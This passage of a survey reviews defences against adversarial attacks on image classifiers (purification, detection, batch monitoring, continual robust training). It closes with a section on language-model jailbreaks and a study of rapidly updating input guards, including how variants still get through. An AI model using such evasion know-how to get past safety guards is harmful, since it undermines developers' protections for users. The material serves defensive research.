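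Jin and Rinard report that their CIFAR-10 networks resisted l2, l-infinity and Wasserstein attacks about as well as existing defences, with roughly a tenth of the computation. A Wasserstein attack limits how much pixel brightness the adversary can move and how far. Their method still requires choosing ε, and it is designed to keep the output stable, whether or not that output is correct.

### Do these gains amount to protection?

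A union accuracy between 5% and 15% gives very little protection against an adversary who can choose the attack. The smoothed l2-trained ResNet-18 classifies 85.21% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly without an attack, but only 11.77% stay correct under every attack in its test. The adversary can therefore fool it on about 86% of the pictures it would otherwise get right. In the twelve-attack table, every model has a union accuracy below 10%, which is what a classifier that always gives the same answer would score.

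Dai and colleagues got one much better result by doubling the ALR penalty to λ = 1 in l2 training. Union accuracy over l2, l-infinity, StAdv and ReColor rose from 1.24% to 31.27%, while clean accuracy fell only from 91.17% to 89.43%. The model trained with MAX on all four attacks reached 37.44%, so a defender who knew only one of the four could get most of that robustness from smoothness.

But this result may depend on the images and the attacks. On CIFAR-100, ALR raised an l-infinity model's union accuracy over the same four types of attack only from 7.45% to 8.62%, while clean accuracy fell by more than five points. The choice of training attack also matters. When Dai and colleagues applied ALR while training on each of the twelve attacks in turn, union accuracy stayed below 0.1% for eight of them, including StAdv, Snow and Elastic, at every penalty strength tried, because l-infinity changes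 still fooled the models almost every time.

Smoothness helps more if the adversary has only one unfamiliar attack and one chance to use it. With both l2 and StAdv, the adversary could fool the original ResNet-18 on about 99% of the pictures it classified correctly, compared with about 60% for the smoothed one. But someone uploading banned images can often try again with another picture, and at a 60% success rate would need fewer than two attempts on average.

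## Can a system clean or refuse suspicious inputs instead?

The defences described so far, including smoothness penalties, change how the defender trains the model. A defender can also act on inputs as they arrive, by cleaning a picture before classifying it, refusing to classify it, or adjusting the model to the pictures it receives. These defences all assume something about what adversarial perturbations look like, though researchers often present them as needing no knowledge of the attack. Dai and Mittal's 2022 classification doesn't discuss them, but in its terms, several need nothing in the knowledge set K.

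### Cleaning a picture with a diffusion model

Purification runs each picture through a generative model and classifies the result. The best-known version is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). It uses a diffusion model trained on clean pictures and no attacks. The system first adds noise to the incoming picture xₐ:

x(t\*) = √α · xₐ + √(1 − α) · ε.

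Here ε is normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level t\* rises. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

If α is 0.9 and colour values run from −1 to 1, an l-infinity perturbation of 8/255 on the usual 0-to-1 scale is at most 0.063 per value. The formula shrinks it to 0.06 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times as large. The diffusion model then replaces the noise with detail typical of clean pictures, and may remove the perturbation too. The procedure does not depend on how the adversary chose the perturbation, so it could work against unknown attacks.

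Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and altered pictures closer together, but not how close they get at a usable noise level. In the example, a perturbation that moves all 3,072 values by the full amount still has an l2 length of about 3.3 after the shrinking, while the noise in any single direction has a standard deviation of 0.32. The noise hides the perturbation in each colour value but not in the picture as a whole. An adversary who knows the diffusion model can therefore look for perturbations that survive.

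Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much erases the content that determines the label. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues set t\*, the diffusion time that controls the amount of noise, to 0.075 against l2 attacks and 0.1 against l-infinity attacks, while 0.15 worked best against StAdv. A defender who chooses t\* by testing against particular attacks is using knowledge of those attacks, even though none of them is used in training.

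With one setting for all three attacks, DiffPure had an accuracy of 88.2% on clean inputs, 70.0% under l-infinity attacks, 70.9% under l2 attacks of size 1 and 55.0% under StAdv. Its accuracy under the two lp attacks was more than twice that of the perceptual training model with an LPIPS limit of 1, but almost ten points lower than that model's under StAdv. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPure is too slow for real-time use and can't defend against colour changes.

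### Attackers who know the defence

The main objection to all these defences is that an attacker who knows how a system processes its inputs can search for perturbations that get through. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) tested nine defences that clean inputs or adjust the model at test time. The attacker had full access to each defence except the state of its random number generator. All nine were less robust than their designers had reported, and none clearly improved on a fixed, adversarially trained model.

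Five of the nine defenses protected a classifier that was already robust. Four of these lowered the classifier's accuracy under attack by 1.0 to 5.5 percentage points. The fifth left accuracy unchanged at 66.6%, although its designers had reported 79.2%.

The other four defences protected classifiers with little or no robustness of their own. Three reached only 3.7% to 12.6% robust accuracy, one of them at a smaller perturbation limit of 2/255. The fourth, a purifier built on a generative model related to diffusion models, reached 33.7%, up from 0% for the bare classifier but less than half of the reported 69.71%. The nine defences also made classification 2 to 518 times slower.

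One of the original tests mistakenly used mostly clean pictures. The defence's designers ran AutoAttack on the underlying classifier and submitted the resulting pictures to the full defence. But AutoAttack returns the unaltered picture when its search fails, which happened often because the classifier was robust. Croce and colleagues measured 60.9% accuracy with this procedure. When they altered every picture, accuracy fell to 52.2%, slightly below the 53.9% that the classifier scored without the defence.

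DiffPure was not among the nine. Nie and colleagues had tried to meet the objection by developing a way to compute gradients through the whole purification process. This gave a lower accuracy than the approximate gradients used to test earlier purifiers, and a stronger evaluation in *DiffAttack* (2023) lowered it again:

| Evaluation of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
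| Approximate gradients, 2022 | 81.40% |
| Gradients through the whole process, 2022 | 70.64% |
| *DiffAttack*, 2023 | 46.88% |

The best comparable adversarially trained networks scored about 65% at the time, so DiffPure fell from ahead of them to well behind with the final figure. Its 2022 scores against l2 attacks and StAdv are probably too high as well, because they came from the same generation of tests.

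*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why approximate gradients can mislead. A common approximation assumes that the purifier returns nearly the same picture it received. This is reasonable for blurring or JPEG compression, but a diffusion purifier substantially changes even clean pictures. The approximate gradient then points the attacker in the wrong direction, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. The paper also finds that purifiers rarely restore the original picture and instead mostly smooth the perturbation or redirect its effect.

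Randomness makes evaluation harder too. When Nie and colleagues replaced DiffPure's random denoising with a deterministic version, robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, while clean accuracy rose slightly. They attribute the difference to randomness protecting the model, but some of it may instead reflect the attacker's difficulty in estimating gradients from random outputs.

Later work has tried to improve both the tests and the purifiers. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) recommends a more reliable procedure for testing purifiers. *ADBM* (2024) builds on it and argues that such tests are worth the heavy computation they require because they help avoid a false sense of security. In its experiments, robustness kept rising with more noise, whereas Nie and colleagues had found that it peaked and then fell. The best noise level may therefore depend on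 how strong the evaluation is.

Slowness is no longer a decisive objection to purification. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) reports cleaning an ImageNet picture in 0.1 seconds. In a test designed for diffusion purifiers, the method beat DiffPure by 5.2 to 17.5 points on six classifiers, though its best robust accuracy was only 53.9%.

Purification's robustness to unfamiliar perturbations is still in doubt. *TARO* (2026) reports a test with smooth perturbations limited by perceptual similarity instead of an lp norm. Two standard diffusion purifiers, including a version of DiffPure, had 0.0% accuracy. The paper's own purifier did substantially better, but the test used only 64 images. The 0.0% isn't comparable with DiffPure's 46.88% because the perturbation sets differ, but it is evidence against the claim that purification works whatever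 the perturbation.

### Refusing pictures one at a time

A detector gives each input a suspicion score, and the system refuses to classify inputs that score above a threshold. The simplest score is the classifier's lack of confidence. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested this on CIFAR-10 against attackers who knew the rule, and 99.37% of the altered pictures that fooled the classifier also got past the detector. The attackers had made altered pictures look less suspicious than genuine ones, so in a random pair of one altered and one genuine picture, the altered one got the higher score only 2.7% of the time.

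Confidence might be more useful if the defender trained the model to be less confident under attack. Stutz, Hein and Schiele proposed this in 2020 as confidence-calibrated adversarial training. The defender generates l-infinity attacks during training, as in ordinary adversarial training, but changes the model's target output. For an unaltered picture, the target is full confidence in the correct label. As the perturbation grows, the target moves towards equal probability for every class, which it reaches at the l-infinity limit. After training, the system refuses a picture if the model's confidence is too low.

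The method is meant to cover unforeseen attacks because a model that is unsure at the edge of the training set may stay unsure beyond it. This is not guaranteed, so the defender has to test it. Ordinary adversarial training instead teaches the model to be confident up to the edge and gives it no target outside. The method needs an attack procedure in K, so the defender has full knowledge only if the adversary uses that procedure.

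Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier, the second network described earlier, also relies on an attack procedure. It starts as a copy of the classifier. The defender then searches within the 8/255 limit for pictures that the classifier assigns to a chosen wrong class and that also fool the verifier. During the search, the defender also pushes each picture's activations towards a "signature", the pattern that distinguishes genuine pictures of the wrong class. The defender trains the verifier to label the resulting pictures correctly. At test time, the system refuses a picture if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's answer.

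The signatures improved the verifier's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures but not its detection of attacks. About 57% of l-infinity attacks got past the verifier with signatures, compared with 51% without them. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed the adversarial training in a separate comparison, the share rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. The protection therefore comes from knowing the l-infinity set. This is consistent with the verifier's weakness against l2 attacks on CIFAR-10.

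Adversarial training of the classifier may protect more pictures. The l-infinity attack fooled Dai and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 on about 43% of the pictures it otherwise labelled correctly. The corresponding figure for the verifier system is over 50%. The verifier system does better on clean pictures, where its classifier is about 93% accurate and the system refuses only 5.55% of inputs.

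### How refusal can flatter a detector

A detection rate means little without the refusal rate on genuine pictures. Suppose a classifier gets every altered picture in a test wrong. A detector that refuses 90% of all pictures at random would stop about 90% of the attacks, compared with about 43% for the verifier, but it would also refuse about 90% of the genuine pictures. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far allowed the verifier to refuse 5% of genuine pictures, it caught 38.8% of l-infinity attacks. At 1%, it caught 21.5%.

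When attacks are rare, even a low refusal rate can mean refusing many genuine pictures for each attack stopped. If 10 of every 10,000 pictures are attacks, the verifier would refuse about 554 genuine pictures to stop four attacks. Someone would have to review the genuine pictures, or their owners would get no answer.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt very high detection scores. Suppose a system accepts every genuine picture, and for any picture within 8/255 of a genuine one it either gives the right label or refuses. A defender could turn it into a classifier that never refuses and withstands every change up to 4/255:

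1. Take the altered picture and search everything within 4/255 of it for a picture that the system accepts.
2. Return the label that the system gives that picture.

The search always finds something, because the original picture is within 4/255 of the input and the system accepts it. Whatever the search finds is within 8/255 of the original, so the system labels it correctly. Florian Tramèr proved a general version of this result in 2022. The search is infeasible in practice, so the result doesn't show that detectors are as hard to build as robust classifiers. But a detector with near-perfect robustness would imply that, at half the perturbation size, a classifier exists that is far more robust than any on RobustBench.

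### Testing a batch of queries

A system that receives many pictures can look for signs of attack in the whole batch. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of recent queries with a reference set of clean pictures. It measures how widely the activations near the end of the classifier spread across the batch, and how much they vary when it adds small random noise to each picture. Adversarial examples often lie close to a boundary between classes, where noise has more effect.

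To set the alarm threshold, the defender mixes the batch with the reference pictures, splits the mixture at random many times, and computes the same statistic for each split. The system raises an alarm if the real statistic exceeds 95% of the random ones. If the batch is clean, the real split is like any random one, so false alarms occur at most 5% of the time, and the defender needs no model of the attack to guarantee this.

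Zhou and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10 with l-infinity changes of up to 4/255:

| Batch | Attacker targets the detector? | Alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 altered | no | 100% |
| 10 altered | yes | 81.8% |
| 20 altered | yes | 99.8% |
| 20 altered, 30 genuine | no | 90.0% |
| 10 altered, 40 genuine | no | 35.0% |
| 50 genuine | | 3.8% |

An attacker who knows the detector can lower the alarm rate, but larger batches mostly restore it. Mixing the altered pictures with genuine ones works better for the attacker. The tests against knowledgeable attackers used batches with no genuine pictures, so an attacker who did both would probably be harder to catch. A single altered picture in a large batch would almost certainly go unnoticed.

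Zhou and colleagues present the method as a monitor that can trigger closer inspection, and as a complement to detectors that judge pictures individually. That seems the right use for it, because at a million queries a day in batches of 50, a 5% false-alarm rate would mean 1,000 false alarms daily. A harmless change in the incoming pictures, such as a new camera, could also raise an alarm if it affected the same properties. The defender needs no attack procedure in K but assumes that attacks disturb at least one of the two properties. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't target changes that affect neither.

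### Models that adapt as they run

In test-time adaptation, a model updates itself using the unlabelled pictures it receives. Researchers designed it for harmless changes in data, such as when a classifier trained on photographs is given paintings. A common method called Tent adjusts the network's normalisation layers, which rescale activations, so that its predictions become more confident. If an attack has caused a wrong prediction, the update can reinforce the mistake and damage later predictions too.

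Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, propose a defence called SAFER that works with Tent and similar methods. For each batch of pictures, the system follows these steps:

1. Make four randomly altered copies of each picture, always including a blur or a filter that removes fine detail.
2. Compare the activations of the five versions across the batch.
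3. Discard the version that agrees least with the others, and weight the rest by their agreement.
4. Average the predictions with these weights, and let Tent update the model from the average.

Koziak and Guo tested SAFER with perturbations computed on a separate model, called a transfer attack. The table shows average accuracy on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

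| Method | No attack | Every picture attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 85.35% | 27.83% |
| Tent with JPEG compression | 84.59% | 75.82% |
| Tent with SAFER | 84.55% | 79.83% |

SAFER recovers nearly all the lost accuracy, but compressing each picture as a JPEG recovers most of it with much less computation. Both remove fine detail, which makes up much of a typical lp perturbation. SAFER therefore needs no attack procedure in K, but it assumes that blurring will weaken the perturbation. Smooth changes such as those in the *TARO* test might survive blurring.

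Koziak and Guo limit their claims to transfer attacks, which they consider the realistic threat to a model that keeps changing. They also report that when the attacker took SAFER's random alterations into account, accuracy on paintings fell from about 80% to between 6% and 7%, and the method of combining the five versions made little difference. SAFER's protection therefore depends on the attacker not knowing, or being unable to exploit, how the system processes its inputs.

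## How can a deployed model be adapted to a newly found attack?

Test-time adaptation changes a model with every batch of images, whether or not anyone is attacking it. A defender can instead wait until a new attack is discovered and then update the model. Dai and Mittal proposed this problem in 2022 as a bridge between partial and full knowledge. The defender starts with approximations of the true attack P and later gets a limited number of queries to P itself. The defender should use these queries to quickly make the model robust to the new attack and all the earlier ones, without retraining from scratch. Dai and Mittal knew of no work on this problem in adversarial machine learning.

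### Resilience as well as robustness

In their 2024 position paper, Dai and colleagues argue that a single fixed model is unlikely to withstand every present and future attack. They point to *MultiRobustBench*, where even the best models failed almost completely under at least one attack. In the usual game between defender and adversary, a defender whose model fails has lost, and the rules don't cover what to do next. Dai and colleagues want defences to be resilient too, which means that the defender can recover from a new attack. They set four requirements:

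- The model stays accurate on unaltered inputs.
- It stays robust against attacks that the adversary has used before.
- It has some robustness against a new attack from the start.
- Soon after the new attack appears, the defender has an updated model that resists it as well as the old ones.

In face authentication, for example, if someone gets past the system with an unexpected change of lighting, the operator should notice the breach and close it before others can use the same trick.

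The problem is hardest when the defender learns about the new attack only from the inputs the system receives. An altered picture arrives without its correct label or the original picture, and most training methods need at least one of these. Adversarial training also usually needs many examples. An adversary who knows that the defender trains on incoming pictures can submit ones that damage the model, which is a poisoning attack.

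Dai and colleagues therefore also define an easier problem, continual adaptive robustness, in which the defender learns the new attack's full formulation. This could happen when researchers publish an attack or a company's security team finds one. The defender can then run the attack on the original training pictures, whose labels are known, and doesn't have to train on anything the adversary submitted.

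### Two tolerances and a grace period

The knowledge set now grows over time. If T(P) is the time when the defender discovers attack P, the knowledge set at time t is

K(t) = { P : T(P) ≤ t }.

In 2025, Dai and colleagues measured the model's performance at time t by its loss under the worst known attack for each example:

L(h, t) = E[ max over P in K(t) of ℓ(h(P(x, y, h)), y) ].

The defender chooses two tolerances, δ_known and a larger δ_unknown, and a grace period Δt. The loss may rise to δ_unknown for Δt after the discovery of each new attack, but must otherwise stay at or below δ_known.

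Suppose the loss counts errors, δ_known is 50%, δ_unknown is 70% and the grace period is one day. The defender deploys a CIFAR-10 model trained on l2 attacks. The adversary starts using StAdv on day 60, and the defender discovers it on day 100. The tolerances and dates are invented, but the errors come from one of Dai and colleagues' models, which they trained with the ALR penalty and then updated in 3.47 hours.

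| Period | Adversary's attacks | K(t) | Highest error allowed | Error on K(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days 0 to 60 | l2 | l2 | 50% | 30.2% |
| Days 60 to 100 | l2, StAdv | l2 | 50% | 30.2% |
| Day 100, before the update | l2, StAdv | l2, StAdv | 70% | 51.8% to 68.7% |
| From day 101 | l2, StAdv | l2, StAdv | 50% | 44.2% |

This model stays within both tolerances. The same network trained and updated without the penalty would exceed both, with an error of at least 97.9% on day 100 and 51.9% after the update.

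The 2025 definition puts no limit on errors under StAdv between days 60 and 100, because K(t) contains only attacks that the defender has discovered. The 2024 version applies the looser tolerance to attacks that only the adversary knows. That is closer to what a defender wants, but the defender can't check whether the model meets this tolerance until someone discovers the attack.

One simple approach is to retrain from scratch on every known attack after each discovery, but this would need a long grace period. Another is to train one model for general robustness and never update it, but current models of this kind would need a very high δ_known.

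### Continual robust training

Dai and colleagues' method, continual robust training, is a compromise between the two. The defender first trains a model adversarially on the initially known attack, with 100 passes through the training data. After each discovery, the defender fine-tunes the model, which means continuing to train it for a short time, here ten passes. There are three ways to choose the attacks for fine-tuning:

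- **Newest attack only.** This ignores the earlier attacks, so the model may lose its robustness to them.
- **Every known attack.** The defender uses Tramèr and Boneh's MAX objective, so each update takes longer as the list grows.
- **One known attack per batch.** The defender draws the attack at random, giving more weight to attacks that the model handles badly.

The third option uses a rule that Croce and Hein published in 2022 for fine-tuning models between lp attacks. The probability of drawing attack P is

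err(P) / (sum of err(Q) over all Q in K(t)),

where err(P) is a running average of the model's loss under P. If the average loss is 0.6 under l2 and 1.8 under StAdv, the defender draws StAdv for three quarters of the batches. As the model improves against StAdv, l2 gets a larger share. Croce and Hein found that training on l1 and l-infinity attacks was enough for robustness to the other lp attacks too. Dai and colleagues applied the rule to other kinds of attack, where no such shortcut is known.

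The defender can also add the ALR penalty in both stages. A bound on the loss gap between two attacks suggests that this should help the model resist new attacks and stay robust to old ones.

### Results for a sequence of four attacks

Dai and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a defender who starts with l2 attacks and then discovers StAdv, l-infinity and ReColor in turn. Fine-tuning on StAdv alone cut accuracy under l2 attacks from 69.7% to 45.45%. With the penalty, it fell only from 69.84% to 62.22%.

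The table gives union accuracy over the attacks known after each update. The hours include initial training and all three updates.

| Attacks used in fine-tuning | Penalty | After StAdv | After l-infinity | After ReColor | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| newest only | no | 41.05% | 7.95% | 2.49% | 16.1 |
| newest only | yes | 55.04% | 36.66% | 19.20% | 27.9 |
| one per batch | no | 48.13% | 28.96% | 29.44% | 15.7 |
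| one per batch | yes | 55.83% | 35.68% | 34.92% | 26.9 |
| all, MAX | no | 51.32% | 35.18% | 36.02% | 26.8 |

Training on only the newest attack fails by the end, even with the penalty. Most of the loss is in StAdv robustness, which falls to 3.93% without the penalty and 25.77% with it. Networks that learn one task after another are known to forget earlier ones. Forgetting is easier to avoid here because the defender still has the earlier attack procedures and can keep training on them.

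Dai and colleagues recommend drawing one attack per batch and using the penalty. MAX fine-tuning without the penalty ends with slightly higher union accuracy in almost the same total time, but the recommended method has higher clean accuracy (87.62% compared with 83.64%) and faster updates. Its last update took 3.35 hours, compared with 8.45 for MAX. Speed matters if adversaries are exploiting the attack while the defender works on the update.

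Retraining from scratch with MAX on all four attacks gave a union accuracy of 37.44% and took 61.09 hours. The recommended method came within about 2.5 points of that in 26.86 hours, and its average accuracy over the four attacks was higher, at 58.85% compared with 54.18%. (Dai and colleagues also give a shorter time for the same initial training, which would reduce the total to about 21 hours.)

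This comparison includes only one retraining, after the last discovery. Retraining with MAX after each of the three discoveries would take about 158 hours, whereas the three updates took less than ten in total. Retraining is faster if each batch uses one of the four attacks, drawn at random. This took 13.15 hours, still about four times as long as a single update, and reached 30.76% accuracy, which is lower than fine-tuning achieved.

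### An update can weaken the model against other attacks

The updates added little to the robustness the model already had from the penalty. Three updates raised its union accuracy over all four attacks from 31.27% to 34.92%.

The first update made the model worse over the four attacks. Fine-tuning with the recommended method on l2 and StAdv reduced its accuracy under l-infinity attacks from 34.00% to 15.36%, and its union accuracy over all four from 31.27% to 15.29%. The defender in this experiment hadn't yet discovered l-infinity attacks, so they wouldn't have seen the drop. An adversary who already had them could have fooled the updated model more easily than the original.

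A defender could look for such drops by keeping a few attacks out of training and testing each update on them. This would only be a partial check, because the result depends on which attacks the defender sets aside. For example, ReColor was also missing from the first update, and accuracy under it fell by only about two points.

### Other images and a different starting attack

Dai and colleagues repeated the experiment on ImageNette and CIFAR-100, and with a sequence in which the defender first knows l-infinity and then discovers StAdv, ReColor and l2. The table shows the final union accuracy over the four attacks.

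| Images | First attack | Retrained with MAX | Fine-tuned with MAX | One per batch | One per batch, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l2 | 37.44% | 36.02% | 29.44% | 34.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity | 37.44% | 41.48% | 37.23% | 38.24% |
| ImageNette | l2 | 55.31% | 41.40% | 36.31% | 42.62% |
| ImageNette | l-infinity | 55.31% | 54.19% | 50.55% | 51.95% |
| CIFAR-100 | l2 | 18.74% | 14.55% | 10.57% | 8.11% |
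| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity | 19.15% | 18.61% | 15.83% | 15.96% |

Retraining does better than the recommended method on the other two datasets, ImageNette and CIFAR-100. When the first attack is l2, retraining leads by almost 13 points on ImageNette and by more than 10 on CIFAR-100, where the penalty lowers union accuracy. Dai and colleagues suggest that robustness to several attacks is hard to achieve on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy is only 60% to 70%.

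The starting attack matters more than the penalty in most of these comparisons. Every fine-tuning method in the table does 3 to 14 points better when the model is first trained on l-infinity. With that start, MAX fine-tuning comes within about a point of retraining on ImageNette and CIFAR-100, and beats it by four points on CIFAR-10. A defender can't control the order in which attacks are discovered, but can choose which known attack to train on first. Dai and colleagues leave open how to choose, and two sequences of the same four attacks are too few to show that l-infinity is generally the better start.

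Longer fine-tuning helped a little in the original CIFAR-10 sequence. With 25 passes per update instead of ten, the recommended method reached 36.83%, but the last update took 7.78 hours instead of 3.35.

The penalty can also help a deployed model that was trained without it. In the 144 pairs of attacks that Dai and colleagues tested on ImageNette, adding the penalty only during fine-tuning generally raised union accuracy over the two attacks but usually lowered clean accuracy. Union accuracy rose by 8.66 points for a model trained on StAdv and then fine-tuned for Kaleidoscope.

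### From a full procedure to a few examples

These experiments don't test Dai and Mittal's proposal, because the defender gets the new attack's complete procedure. Fine-tuning on the newest attack alone for ten passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures requires half a million altered pictures, all made with that attack. In the 2022 paper's terms, the defender moves from partial to full knowledge with each new attack, and never has to adapt using only a few queries.

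Dai and colleagues mention one earlier paper, *Continual Adversarial Defense* (2023), that also adapts an image classifier to a sequence of attacks. Its attacks all search the same l-infinity set in different ways, so the defender faces unfamiliar algorithms but no new kind of perturbation.

A defender with only a few captured pictures has less information, because the adversary made them to fool an earlier version of the model. Montasser and colleagues proved a limit on how many times a live attacker can succeed against a defender who learns from one success at a time. The limit holds only if the defender receives the true label after each success and the model class contains a perfectly robust model.

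In the position paper, Dai and colleagues suggest two ways to get the missing information. A detector could flag suspicious pictures for people to label, or a generative model could estimate what each picture looked like before the attack. Both would have to withstand the new attack. If they worked, the defender would have pairs of original and altered pictures, the data Wong and Kolter's generator learns from. But Wong and Kolter trained it on large collections of pairs, so it might not learn a useful perturbation set from a few.

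### Rapid response in language models

A jailbreak is a way of writing prompts that gets a language model to give harmful answers that its developers trained it to refuse. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a developer can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. They argue that years of research on defending image classifiers have brought limited progress, so developers of language models should prepare to respond quickly to new attacks instead of relying on a fixed defence.

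Their benchmark covers six published jailbreak strategies and three language models, including GPT-4o. A separate model called an input guard checks each prompt before the main model answers it. The test has four steps:

1. The defender sees a few successful prompts from each strategy, in some tests only one.
2. Another language model writes imitations of them that keep the strategy but ask for something else. This step, called proliferation, produces 1,000 attempts per strategy.
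3. The defender updates the defence using the examples, the imitations and a set of harmless prompts.
4. The updated system faces new prompts from the same strategies, and from variants of them that were not among the examples. The harmful requests are also new.

Peng and colleagues compared five ways to carry out the third step. Fine-tuning the input guard worked best. With one example per strategy, it cut the success rate of the original strategies by an average of 99.6% and that of the variants by 93.6%. Text-matching rules written by a language model also reduced the success of the original strategies more than fifteenfold, but did considerably worse on the variants, probably because they depend more on the exact wording of the examples.

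The fine-tuned guard gave much better protection when it was trained on more imitations. This is perturbation modelling in Dai and Mittal's sense, since the defender uses a few outputs of the true attack P to build a much larger approximation P′ and trains on that. Having a few examples is weaker than being able to query the attack, because the defender can't choose which request or which model the attack is applied to. The experiment is still much closer to the 2022 proposal than continual robust training is.

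All five methods made the system refuse more harmless prompts, and the fine-tuned guard had the smallest increase. Peng and colleagues note that its increase may have been smaller because the harmless prompts in training and testing came from the same collection of user conversations, which the original guard had probably not been trained on. Refusals might rise more for users whose prompts differ from those in the collection.

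An input guard also has an easier task than an image classifier, which has to give an altered picture its correct label. The guard only has to recognise that a prompt is an attack, so one example per strategy may be enough for a guard but not for a classifier.

The variants are a limited test of how attackers would respond. They come from fixed sets of prompts, so no attacker in the benchmark studies the updated guard to find a way around it. The tests of purifiers and detectors showed that defences often do much worse against attackers who adapt in this way.

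Peng and colleagues also assume that the developer can identify successful jailbreaks by reviewing the model's past answers. This leaves a period in which the attack works, like days 60 to 100 in the earlier timeline. Some attacks will also get through after the update. If a variant originally worked half the time, a 93.6% reduction would leave it working about 3% of the time, or roughly once in 31 attempts. A developer might block an account long before its 31st attempt, but an attacker with many accounts could keep going. Rapid response is therefore better suited to preventing misuse that needs many harmful answers than misuse that needs only one.
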